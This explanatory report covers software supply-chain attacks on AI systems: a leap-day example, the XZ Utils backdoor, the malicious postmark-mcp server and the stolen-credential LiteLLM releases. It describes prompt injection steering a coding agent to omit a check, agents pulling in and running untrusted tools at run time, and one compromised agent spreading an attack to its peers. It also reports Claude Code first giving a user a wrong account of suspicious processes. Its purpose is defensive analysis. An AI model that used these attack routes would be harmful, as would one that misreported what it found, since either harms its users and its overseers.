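# Software supply-chain attacks on AI systems: hostile suppliers, compromised suppliers and honest bugs

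## How software reaches an AI system, and three ways a flaw gets in

A software supply chain is the series of people, tools and services that code passes through between its author and the machine that runs it. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts harmful code into something the target is going to install anyway. In the best-known case, attackers broke into the system on which SolarWinds built Orion, a platform companies use to manage their networks, and planted a program that inserted malicious code into each build. About 18,000 customers, including government agencies, downloaded the compromised software, according to *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (Ladisa, Plate and colleagues, 2022).

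AI systems depend on software supply chains as much as other software does, and in some ways more. The program that loads a language model and answers requests depends on libraries that outsiders wrote. An AI agent, meaning a model that acts through tools (by running commands, for example), may install software during a task, load extensions that strangers published, or run code that another agent has just written. Any of this code can contain a flaw. The same flawed lines can come from an author who added them deliberately, an intruder who altered an honest author's code, or an author who made a mistake.

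### From the author to the machine

In an invented example, agent A, a coding agent, writes a short date function that agent B, at another company, later uses to issue door passes. The function takes a pass's start date and returns its expiry date, one year later. It adds one to the year and leaves the day and month unchanged, which works for every date except 29 February. For a pass that starts on 29 February 2028, the expiry date would be 29 February 2029, which does not exist, so the function returns nothing. B's program treats a pass with no expiry date as one that never expires.

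Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, provides convenient names for the stages between A and B. SLSA's *Terminology* defines a supply chain as a graph of sources, builds, dependencies and packages. The definition is recursive, so the supply chain of a piece of software includes the whole supply chain of everything that went into it.

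Suppose the function takes the longer route, through an open-source project. A submits it to the project's source repository, which holds the code, the build settings and a record of every change. As a contributor, A can propose a change but not make one. The maintainers, who can change the project's code and publish its releases, review the proposal and merge it. It's possible that nobody knows the real names of any of these people. Ladisa and colleagues describe how even an anonymous account can gain trust through a series of good contributions and may become a maintainer. Attackers have exploited this stage both with and without authorized access, and SLSA lists examples of each. A contractor for the cryptocurrency project SushiSwap used his access to the repository to redirect funds to himself. Intruders broke into the server that held the source code of the programming language PHP and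 inserted two malicious changes.

The next stage is the build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a package, which is a unit of reusable code with a name and a version number. The pipeline first downloads the project's dependencies, the other packages that the software needs, then usually runs some tests and writes out a finished file. The SolarWinds attack targeted this stage. Malicious code that enters here is not in the repository, so someone reading the source will not find it. It is also harder to find in the package, particularly if a compiler has turned the code into machine code.

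The package then goes to a registry, a public store such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. The registry maps each package name to a particular file. Publishing a release leaves the old file unchanged and points the name to a new one. Anyone who can change this mapping decides what everyone who asks for the name will receive, which is why attackers go after publishing credentials. At Codecov, a company that makes a code-testing tool, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location from which customers downloaded the tool. There may also be mirrors and caches between the registry and the user, and somebody could swap the file at any of them.

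In the last step, B's machine installs the date package. B asks a package manager for it by name. The package manager chooses a version, fetches the file, and then does the same for the package's dependencies and their dependencies, known as transitive dependencies. One request can bring in dozens or hundreds of packages, each with its own author, repository and pipeline. Python and JavaScript packages can also run code during installation, so B's machine may execute a stranger's program before B has called any function. In the event-stream case, named after a JavaScript package, an attacker controlled one innocuous dependency and published a malicious version of it with no matching change in the source code.

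### What AI systems add

Model-serving software, which loads a trained model onto processors and turns requests into answers, reaches its users in the way just described. Ladisa and colleagues note that Python packages normally contain readable source code, but many Python libraries for machine learning wrap compiled C or C++ programs, so anyone inspecting such a package can read only part of what will run.

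Tools are a newer way for software to reach an AI system. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. Bhardwaj (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* that a server declares the form of each tool's inputs and outputs, but not the permissions the tool needs. A server that offers file search may also run arbitrary commands, and the protocol cannot detect or prevent this.

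A skill is a package that extends an agent with written instructions, which can do harm on their own, and often with code. Bhardwaj's main example is OpenClaw, which he calls the largest open-source agent framework, with 228,000 GitHub stars in February 2026. A developer installs an OpenClaw skill with a single command, and the skill then runs with all the agent's system privileges. When he wrote, authors could publish skills without a review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill would do. He divides the life of a skill into five phases, which are authorship, publication, installation, execution and persistence of state. The first four match the steps that A's function went through. He adds the fifth because an agent keeps memory and settings that can outlast the session in which a skill ran.

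Agents also change who chooses the dependencies, and when. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, contrasts programs whose developers choose the dependencies before deployment with agents that acquire them while they work. In its example, an agent has to book a trip to Berlin. It searches the web for hotels, reads in a blog that one hotel gives a corporate discount through an online interface, and then downloads and runs the Python library that the blog recommends. The people who deployed the agent had never heard of that library. The survey divides this process into three stages. In discovery, the agent goes from a need to a named tool; in implementation, it fetches and loads the code; and in invocation, it runs the code with particular arguments and permissions. An attacker can interfere with discovery without touching any existing software,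 for instance by publishing a tool whose description closely matches common requests, or by registering a package name that models tend to make up.

The contrast is somewhat overstated. They write that when a conventional program imports numpy, a standard numerical library, the name resolves to one specific file before deployment. That is true where the developers have fixed the exact file, but many have not. Their description of the conventional upstream as a "verified vendor" also fits badly with open-source software, which has many anonymous contributors. Still, the timing does differ. A security team can list what a conventional program will load and inspect it before the program goes live, but no such list exists for what an agent will later decide to install.

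In the shortest chain, A sends the date function to B in a message, and B runs it. The code skips the repository, the pipeline and the registry, so it has no version number or record of changes, and quite possibly no human has read it. SLSA defines source as material that people directly wrote or reviewed. Code that passes between agents without a person looking at it does not meet that definition, so strictly speaking, the chain has no source. The code may also travel beyond B. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent in a company's network of agents can spread an attack through its peers' trust until the whole network is compromised.

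### Two questions and three classes

From here on, a supplier is any person, company, project or AI agent that provides code another system runs. The ways a flaw can get into a supplier's code differ in whether the author intended the flaw and whether the code that arrived is the code the author made.

| Class | Did the author intend the flaw? | Is it the author's code? | How the 29 February flaw came about |
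|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile supplier | Yes | Yes | A left out the leap-day case on purpose, so that an accomplice could obtain a pass that never expires |
| Compromised supplier | No | No | A handled the leap day correctly; an attacker with A's publishing credentials deleted those lines |
| Honest bug | No | Yes | A did not think of leap days |

(In the remaining combination an author plants one flaw and an intruder adds another. It is possible, but it amounts to two flaws with two histories.)

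B receives exactly the same lines each time. In the compromised version, the attacker only removed code, though people tend to imagine an attacker adding something, such as a strange block of code or a connection to an unknown server. Ladisa and colleagues count removals as malicious code too, and their example is the removal of a check on a user's permissions.

If A has kept a copy of what it wrote, B can compare that copy with the file it received, and a mismatch shows that the supplier was compromised. The comparison fails if the attacker has also altered A's copy. It also can't distinguish a hostile supplier from an honest bug, because in both cases the file is exactly what A made. To tell those two apart, B would have to look outside the code, at what A was asked to do, what else A has written, or who stood to gain. Ladisa and colleagues likewise conclude that telling planted vulnerabilities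 from accidental ones requires an analysis of the context in which the change arose.

In *Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon set out to define "backdoor" rigorously, because researchers and journalists had been using the word casually. They also introduce the notion of deniability to reason about whether anyone can attribute a backdoor to the person who put it there. Deniability is the hostile supplier's advantage, and the leap-day function is highly deniable because many honest programmers have made the same mistake.

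Some cases are hard to place in the table. The distinction between a hostile supplier and a compromised one depends on whether the person who wrote the harmful code was entitled to put it where it went. The SushiSwap contractor therefore counts as a hostile supplier, because he wrote the change himself and used access he legitimately had. One could also say that the project was the supplier and that he compromised it, since he acted against the project that had hired him.

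The boundaries are harder to draw when A is an AI agent. "Intended" then has to mean something an investigator could in principle check, such as whether the failure was a goal in A's instructions or recorded reasoning. A may also have read a web page where somebody had planted instructions to leave out the leap-day case, a technique known as prompt injection. A would then have written every line, but under an outsider's direction. This case probably belongs with the compromised supplier because the purpose was not A's, although comparing files would show nothing wrong.

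### Who can bring about the trigger

A flaw's trigger is the input or condition under which it takes effect. A third question is who can cause the trigger, and it applies to all three classes. How much a flaw matters often depends on the answer.

In the example, the source of the start date determines who can trigger the flaw and when. If B's program takes the date from the computer's clock, an attacker can only wait until 29 February 2028, when everyone who collects a pass will get a permanent one, whether or not anyone planned it. If visitors enter the date on a form, anyone can get a permanent pass immediately by typing "29 February". That includes people who had no part in creating the flaw and people who came across it by accident. Security engineers use the term reachability for whether input that an attacker controls can reach the flawed code.

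The two versions resemble the old terms "logic bomb" and "trapdoor". *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) defines a logic bomb, or time bomb, as code that stays dormant until a certain time or event, and a trapdoor as hidden code that responds to a special input. Its example of a trapdoor is a cash machine with an extra condition in its PIN check, so that one secret number works with every card. Such a trapdoor narrows the answer to the third question, because only someone who knows the number can use it. Attackers can narrow it further by making malicious code run only on one operating system or only inside one customer's program, which lets them spread a package widely and harm a single target.

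How a flaw got in does not determine how dangerous it is. A flaw planted by a hostile supplier may depend on a condition that never occurs on B's machine, while anyone on the internet may be able to exploit an honest bug. Landwehr and colleagues wrote that an inadvertent flaw can be as dangerous as a malicious one if an intruder exploits it.

### Where the classes come from

Researchers have sorted flaws by how they came about since at least that 1994 paper, which came from the United States Naval Research Laboratory. Its authors collected 50 documented flaws, mostly in operating systems, and classified each by how it had entered the system (its "genesis"), when it had entered, and where it was located. Under genesis, they separated intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divided the intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious. Their chart shows 10 malicious flaws, 8 that were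 intentional but not malicious, and 32 inadvertent ones. They warned against reading much into the proportions because they had picked the cases for variety and most were already old.

They drew the distinction because it affects how to spend money on security. If most flaws are accidents, more code review and testing ought to reduce them. If the flaws that matter most are planted deliberately, they thought review and testing were much less likely to help, and suggested that the money might do more good if spent on penetration testing, virus detection and hiring trustworthy programmers.

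The middle category, intentional but not malicious, covers features that somebody added on purpose and that turned out to create a vulnerability, such as a shortcut around the security controls that was added for testing and never removed. A's flaw would fall into this category if A had noticed the leap-day gap and decided that staff could handle those few passes by hand. In the three classes used here, that would be an honest bug, because A meant to leave a gap in the function but did not mean to hand out permanent passes.

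The genesis scheme has two weaknesses when applied to code from outside. First, it does not cover whether the code is authentic. Landwehr and colleagues knew that an intruder could alter source files, and that a tampered editor or compiler could do so without an honest programmer's knowledge, but they classed both an intruder's work and a disloyal programmer's work as "malicious". Anyone deciding whether to keep trusting a supplier needs to distinguish the two. Second, they were too confident about identifying intent. They granted that an author could disguise a malicious flaw as an accident, yet expected to be able to tell the difference in practice, because "inadvertently created Trojan horse programs are hardly likely". That is a fair argument about Trojan horses, which are programs that appear useful but abuse their user's rights, but it does not apply to a missing line of code for leap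 days, which a programmer could easily omit by accident.

There is an older dispute over whether planted code counts as a flaw. Howard objected that the flaw is the defect that let a virus into a system, not the virus itself, and *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* endorses this objection. In a supply chain, the altered lines in a package and the stolen password used to publish them both deserve attention. Here, "flaw" means the altered lines, because B executes them.

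Ladisa and colleagues reviewed 183 scientific works, together with incident reports and blog posts, and arranged what they found as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the alternative ways of reaching it branching out below. The goal is to get malicious code into an open-source package so that it runs on its users' machines. The tree lists 107 distinct ways to do this, supported by 94 real attacks or vulnerabilities. A follow-up by Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2023), raises the number of ways to 117.

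The first level of the tree has three branches, which differ in how much the attacker interferes with existing projects. An attacker can create and advertise a new malicious package, give a malicious package a name that people will confuse with a legitimate one ("dajngo" for the web framework "django"), or subvert a legitimate package. An attacker who does either of the first two is a hostile supplier from the start. The third branch is by far the largest, and most of it concerns compromised suppliers, with attacks on accounts, repositories, build systems and registries. It also includes the contributor who sends an honest project a harmless-looking change that completes a vulnerability already partly present in the code.

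The tree covers only attacks, so it has no place for honest bugs. It also leaves out insiders, such as a long-standing maintainer who turns against his users. It assumes that the attacker starts as an outsider with no special access, although he may talk his way into becoming a maintainer. Ladisa and colleagues concentrate on how malicious code gets in and treat what triggers it as a side issue. Their tree would help an investigator work out which route somebody had used to remove A's leap-day check, but it would not help B judge whether anyone intended the check to be missing or who could exploit its absence.

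### The standard controls

Defenders commonly use six controls on code that comes from outside.

- A signature is a cryptographic mark on a file which shows that the holder of a particular key approved it and that nobody has changed it since.
- A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which pipeline built a package and from which source.
- A bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, much like the list of ingredients on a packet of food.
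- Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version or file hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), so that new releases do not come in automatically.
- Scanning is an automated search of code and packages for known vulnerabilities or for patterns typical of malicious software.
- Sandboxing means running code in an enclosed environment that limits which files, network connections and other resources it can reach.

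## XZ Utils and postmark-mcp: suppliers who earned trust and then abused it

Signatures and provenance attestations do not help against a hostile supplier, because the signature is genuine and the attestation is true. Users tend to rely instead on how long the supplier has been around and whether earlier releases caused trouble. An attacker spent more than two years building that kind of record in the XZ Utils case, while the publisher of postmark-mcp, a tool for AI agents, needed about two days.

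### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

XZ Utils is a widely used set of compression tools for Linux. Lasse Collin, who had helped design its file format, ran the project for years as an unpaid hobby. On several popular versions of Linux, sshd, the program administrators use to log in remotely, depends indirectly on the project's library, liblzma. Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that this dependency comes from Debian and several other distributions, not from sshd's developers. The distributions modify sshd to report to systemd, which starts and stops services, and systemd's library depends on liblzma. Anyone who controlled this small project could therefore get code into the login program of a great many servers.

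*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and code changes. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a settings file for text editors. A month later he sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds, which produce the same file every time and so help people detect tampering. More patches followed, and Collin merged the first of them in February 2022.

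In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long, although Collin had already merged four. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. In June Kumar wrote that "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer." Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June, Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

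Nobody has proved that the attacker was behind Kumar and Ens. *Closing the Chain* (2025) calls them suspected sock puppets, false identities that make one person look like several. The journalist Brian Krebs observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases. The timeline concludes that the pressure worked, which is a little stronger than the dates support. Collin had already written on 19 May, before most of the complaints, that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. The emails may have hastened a decision that an overworked volunteer with one competent helper would have made anyway. (An AI agent has since put pressure on a maintainer too, in a case that a later section describes.)

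By the end of December 2022 Jia Tan was merging changes himself, and in March 2023 he published his first release. He also redirected to himself the bug reports from Google's fuzzing service, which tests programs automatically with huge numbers of odd inputs. In June 2023 a "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that let liblzma choose between versions of a function as it started up. The backdoor later depended on this mechanism. Two weeks after Jansen's change went in, Jia Tan disabled the mechanism in Google's fuzzing builds. Jansen's change may have been innocent, but he has no other presence online, and he reappeared in March 2024 to ask Debian to adopt the backdoored release.

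Jia Tan did a lot of honest work. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 of his patches across several projects. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, went through the history of XZ Utils and found only eight commits (recorded changes) containing malicious code. Most of the rest was documentation and translation, which earns credit without attracting much scrutiny. They also judge that he reviewed other people's code reasonably well, even when it was fairly complicated.

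A 2021 change by the same user to another project, libarchive, may have been an early warning. It replaced a function with a less secure one, according to an Ars Technica account quoted in Schneier's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. No one noticed at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports no known malicious content in his first contributions to XZ itself. Przymus and Durieux mention other signs that look odd in retrospect, such as how much time he put in, but concede that an enthusiastic and skilled volunteer would have looked much the same.

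### A release archive that differed from the source

Linux distributions often build a program from a release archive that the maintainer prepares, rather than from the source repository. The archive normally contains extra generated build scripts, so a difference between the two is not suspicious in itself. The attacker exploited this by splitting the backdoor between the archive and the repository.

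On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added most of the harmful code to the repository, disguised as compressed test files. The project already had many such files. According to its documentation, people had made many of them by hand, and no more readable source existed. The next day he published version 5.6.0, whose archive included a build script he had altered. When a distribution built the package, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and put it into liblzma.

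Collin writes on his page about the incident that the test files are harmless without this triggering code, and that the triggering code was never in the repository. A person reading all the public source would therefore have found no instruction that used the hidden code. Building the library from the repository would have produced a clean copy, which is why rebuilding from source is among the defences discussed later. Collin also confirms that Jia Tan created and signed both backdoored archives, so anyone who checked the signatures would have found them valid.

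The script acted only if it was running on a common type of processor as part of a package build for Debian or a distribution of the Red Hat family. Freund thought the package-build condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

### Half a second

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, came across the backdoor while investigating why remote logins on a test version of Debian were using so much processor time. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), he first took the problem for an ordinary loss of performance. When he timed a login attempt under a username that did not exist, the server refused it after 0.299 seconds with the old library and 0.807 seconds with the new one.

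He traced the extra time to liblzma, which was searching tables of function names in memory so it could replace one of sshd's own functions. He first assumed someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found the same code in the project's official archives. He told Debian and a private list of distributors on 28 March 2024, and published his findings the next day. By then, the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release systems, including a test version of Fedora. Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

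Freund also considered whether Jia Tan was himself a victim, and so a compromised supplier rather than a hostile one. He thought this less likely because the activity had gone on for weeks and Jia Tan had discussed his supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Those fixes were for errors that Red Hat's distributions had started to see on 4 March from Valgrind, a tool that detects misuse of memory. The errors came from the backdoor's entry point. Jia Tan published a change that purported to solve the problem but was unrelated to it. The next day, he replaced the two test files with versions containing a repaired backdoor and said he had regenerated them to make them easier to reproduce. His record had got him access to the project, and it also led people to accept his explanation when a standard tool reported errors caused by the backdoor.

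In late February a developer proposed that systemd's library stop loading liblzma, which would have defeated the attack. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the proposal led the attacker to speed up the schedule. Haste would help explain the mistakes, though nobody outside the operation knows whether this is what happened.

### A trigger locked to a secret key

Testers normally give a program many inputs and look for a wrong response, but no input they could construct would have produced one from the XZ backdoor. Patrakov (2024), replying to Freund under the same title, passed on a preliminary explanation by the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda.

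The backdoor relied on digital signatures. A signer makes signatures with a private key, and others check them with a related public key. There is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one. The backdoor contained the attacker's public key and used it to check a particular kind of login request for a hidden command with a valid signature. If it found one, the server ran the command before anyone had logged in. Otherwise, the backdoor passed the request to the normal code, and the server behaved as usual.

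Securelist's later analysis, *XZ backdoor*, adds that the signature also covered a fingerprint of the individual server's key, so an investigator who recorded a working command on one server could not replay it on another. Valsorda concluded that, unless the attacker had made a coding mistake, nobody could write a reliable scanner to find affected servers over the network.

The XZ backdoor is harder to trigger than the trapdoor in Landwehr and colleagues' example, a cash machine that accepts one secret number with every card. Anyone who reads the cash machine's program learns the number. Analysts have read the XZ backdoor in detail but still can't issue a command to an unmodified copy, because the code never contained the private key. More testing would not have helped either, because forging a signature is so improbable that no feasible number of attempts would make a difference. A later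 section works out the arithmetic for triggers that are merely rare.

The signature check protected victims from other criminals, who could not have used the backdoor, but it did not hide the backdoor's side effects. Freund measured the delay caused by a slow search through memory, which ran when sshd started, before the backdoor had checked any signature. The delay and the Valgrind errors were the attacker's mistakes, and a defender can't count on the next attacker making them.

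### postmark-mcp

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. It had written an MCP server that let AI assistants send messages through its service, and the code was available on GitHub. In its statement on the incident, Postmark says it had never published this server on npm. On 15 September 2025, somebody else published a working copy of the code there under the name postmark-mcp.

The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. It differed from the original by one line, which put the publisher's address in the blind-copy field of every outgoing message. Recipients couldn't see the blind copy, and neither could the agent, which supplied only fields such as the recipient, subject and text. The server added the extra address itself and then reported that the email had been sent.

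The security company Koi, which discovered the change, says the tool "worked flawlessly" for fifteen versions, and Postmark's statement gives the same number. Koi also describes the clean versions as 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, which would make sixteen if the publisher skipped none. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

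Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates the first version to 15 September and the last, 1.0.18, to 17 September, so all of the clean versions came out within about two days. That looks more like someone fixing a new package as he goes than a long record of reliable service. Koi, however, writes that developers had come to depend on the tool, and warns of packages that stay legitimate "for months" before turning malicious. Postmark says that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions".

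Koi's estimate that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day also needs care. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that these represented 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a guess, and every step is open to doubt. The Hacker News gives 1,643 downloads over the life of the package, so at most one week could have reached 1,500. Some of those downloads must have been of a clean version. One organisation can also download a package many times, as can automated systems that nobody uses to send email. The number of victims may be far below 300, and neither Koi nor Postmark has published a count of confirmed victims.

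Koi gives two accounts of the publisher that are hard to reconcile. In one, he is a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a respectable body of work who for some reason turned on his users. In the other, he impersonated Postmark from the beginning. He had published 31 other packages, so he had some history. When Koi contacted him, he did not answer, and he deleted the package from npm, but the installed copies kept running.

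The postmark-mcp developer probably counts as a hostile supplier, but the evidence of intent is thinner than for Jia Tan. A developer testing an email tool might well send himself a copy of each message and then forget to remove the line that does so. Koi does not discuss this possibility. However, the line was still there in version 1.0.18, and an honest developer who had made this mistake would have had every reason to warn his users. If someone had broken into the developer's account, the stolen mail would presumably have gone elsewhere, but Koi thinks the receiving address belonged to another of his projects.

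### What the record was worth

| | XZ Utils | postmark-mcp |
|---|---|---|
| Honest period | Almost 28 months from the first patch to the first backdoored release | About two days |
| Cost to the attacker | Hundreds of patches, code reviews and releases, and probably several false identities | Copying public code and publishing it under a company's name |
| Size of the change | Eight commits and an altered build script | One line |
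| Trigger | A command signed with the attacker's private key | Any email |
| Who noticed | A database engineer looking into slow logins | A security company's automated check for changes in behaviour |
| From harmful release to public warning | 34 days | 8 days |

The postmark-mcp attack was cruder than the XZ Utils one and was discovered sooner, though eight days is a long time for a plainly readable line that affected every message. Koi says that its product flagged the change as soon as it appeared and that no traditional security tool would have done so. The first claim is hard to check, because Koi sells the product and did not publish its report until 25 September. The second has some support. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security assessment of version 1.0.18, lists malware but no known vulnerabilities, so a scanner that only looks up known vulnerabilities would have found nothing.

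A supplier's good record is some evidence that its next release will be safe. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 20 out of 10,000 suppliers are hostile, of whom 15 attack in their first release and 5 wait until their sixteenth. A user who installs a first release from a random supplier has a 15 in 10,000 chance of being attacked. After fifteen clean releases, the 15 early attackers have been exposed and only 5 of the remaining 9,985 suppliers are hostile, so the risk is about two thirds lower. Clean releases are evidence of honesty only to the extent that a hostile supplier would have been less likely to produce them. The record can't reduce the risk any further because the 5 patient attackers have behaved exactly like honest suppliers up to that point.

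The proportions also depend on what users do. If everyone insisted on fifteen clean releases, attackers would have no reason to strike earlier, and some of the impatient ones would learn to wait.

A supplier's record is better evidence of competence than of good intent. Someone who has written and reviewed code well for two years will probably make fewer mistakes in the third, so the record helps in judging the risk of honest bugs. Jia Tan's record correctly showed that he was a capable maintainer, and he used the same ability to build the backdoor.

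One can argue that reputation, though an imperfect check, at least makes an attack harder. XZ supports this. The attacker had to do years of skilled work for a single attempt, and lost the identity, the access and the backdoor when Freund published his findings. Waiting was also risky, since systemd's developers nearly closed the backdoor's route by accident while tidying up their dependencies. This much work and risk must deter most criminals. It is less likely to deter a government or a well-funded group, for whom access to servers around the world is well worth a few years of one programmer's time.

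The argument applies much less to postmark-mcp, where the honest period took almost no effort. The publisher relied mainly on Postmark's reputation, which he got by using its name. Users could have checked Postmark's own documentation, as the company now advises, and they would not have found this package there. Because that checks who the supplier is, it would have worked on the first day as well as after fifteen versions. Reputation makes an attack harder only if users check the part of it that is hard to fake. A publisher can choose any version number, but a publication date is somewhat better evidence. A rule against installing packages less than a month old would have kept this one out altogether, because it was gone from npm within ten days.

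Even a track record that once took a lot of work may be getting easier to build. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan used automatic translation for languages he did not know, and they point out that language models could now produce much of the work that earned him credibility. They suggest crediting automated contributions to the tool rather than to the person who submits them, so that nobody gains a reputation from work a program did. The rule is sensible for honest contributors, but it depends on people disclosing which work was automated, and an attacker could lie about that.

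## LiteLLM: a trusted package published with stolen credentials

An attacker who steals a trusted maintainer's credentials does not have to spend years earning trust. Twice in 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish altered versions of LiteLLM, a widely used Python package for working with language models. The March attackers uploaded two versions to PyPI, and the October attacker made the project's own build pipeline publish another.

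### What LiteLLM has access to

LiteLLM lets a program call more than a hundred language models through one interface. A company can use it as a library in its own software, or run it as a proxy server that forwards requests from many programs to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a model on the company's own machines. The proxy also keeps logs and enforces spending limits. It needs an API key for each provider, a secret string that identifies the account to charge, and anyone who steals a key can run models at the owner's expense. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that this puts the most valuable keys of a company's AI systems in one place.

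Many people also have LiteLLM installed only because another package they use depends on it. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research tools, counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM directly. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found that 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the malicious March versions.

### From a security scanner to PyPI

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy, a scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. On 19 March, a group calling itself TeamPCP took over an account that Trivy's developers used for automated jobs and published a malicious release of the scanner. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a companion tool that runs Trivy on GitHub, so projects set to use an old version by its label received the malicious code instead. The code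 stole credentials from the machines that ran it.

Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy through npm and tools from the security company Checkmarx to LiteLLM, and then to the Python package telnyx on 27 March. The attackers could use credentials stolen in one compromise to carry out another.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer write in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that all the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the Docker registries. The Trivy scanner only needed to read the code, but it could read those credentials too, so a compromised scanner could lead to a malicious release. LiteLLM also had not pinned Trivy to a specific version, so the pipeline installed whichever version was current.

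The evidence for this route is incomplete. Boost Security examined a sample of LiteLLM's build logs from 19 to 24 March and found that every run had installed the previous, clean version of Trivy. The malicious version may have run in another job or on a developer's machine. OSV's *Two litellm versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) names Trivy as the cause without qualification, but that may only repeat what LiteLLM believed. Trivy is still the most likely explanation, because of the timing and because the same group claimed both attacks. Boost Security also found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including the PyPI credentials.

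At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. The malicious code was in the proxy server and ran only when a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which added a file that Python executes every time it starts. Running any Python program on a machine with 1.82.8 installed would therefore set off the theft, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

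According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys for logging in to servers, access tokens for Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines), and environment variables, where programs often keep their API keys. OSV's advisory adds command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also tried to spread through any Kubernetes cluster it could reach and to install a second program that would fetch further instructions.

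### The crash that gave it away

That morning, Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was using a code editor that started an MCP server dependent on LiteLLM. The package manager automatically fetched version 1.82.8 six minutes after its release. The package's startup file launched a second Python process to steal data. Every new Python process also ran the startup file, so the second process launched a third, and so on. About 11,000 processes froze the laptop, and McMahon forced it to restart at 11:09.

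FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this runaway copying a bug in the malware, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* also describes it as unintended. As with XZ Utils, an engineer discovered the attack by investigating a performance problem that the attackers had not meant to cause.

McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the conversation. The agent first told him that one of its own sessions had probably got stuck in a loop and that the suspicious encoded commands were a normal way to run Python. He kept asking, and at 11:40 the agent found the startup file. At 11:58 he had the agent download a fresh copy of the package in an isolated environment to confirm that the file came from PyPI. He then reported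 it.

He may not have been the only person to notice. Boost Security records that a researcher using the name isfinne posted a warning on LiteLLM's GitHub page at 11:48, but does not explain how isfinne found the problem. The bug was in the startup file, which 1.82.7 did not have. If the attackers had stopped at 1.82.7, they would have reached fewer machines but might have gone unnoticed for longer.

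The attackers also controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, and at 12:49 they used it to close isfinne's warning. Of the 334 comments below the warning, 293 were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!", posted from 123 accounts that mostly seem to belong to real developers whose credentials had been stolen. The problem would have looked solved to a worried user who visited the project's page. Shortly afterwards, the attackers made 70 of the company's private repositories public in just over three minutes.

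### Forty minutes or three hours

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, is in the best position to know, and its *Incident Report* (2026) puts the quarantine 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload, at about 13:11. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) gives about three hours, with the quarantine at about 13:38.

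The two shorter figures cannot be right, because McMahon was still able to download 1.82.8 at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI says it received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, which matches the time FutureSearch gives for McMahon's email to PyPI.

The download counts also suggest that the malicious versions were available for more than 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of them. It estimates that people and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 119,000 downloads would have taken about 70 minutes, even if every install had received a malicious version. FutureSearch's lower count of 46,996 covers only 46 minutes, which FutureSearch believed was the whole period.

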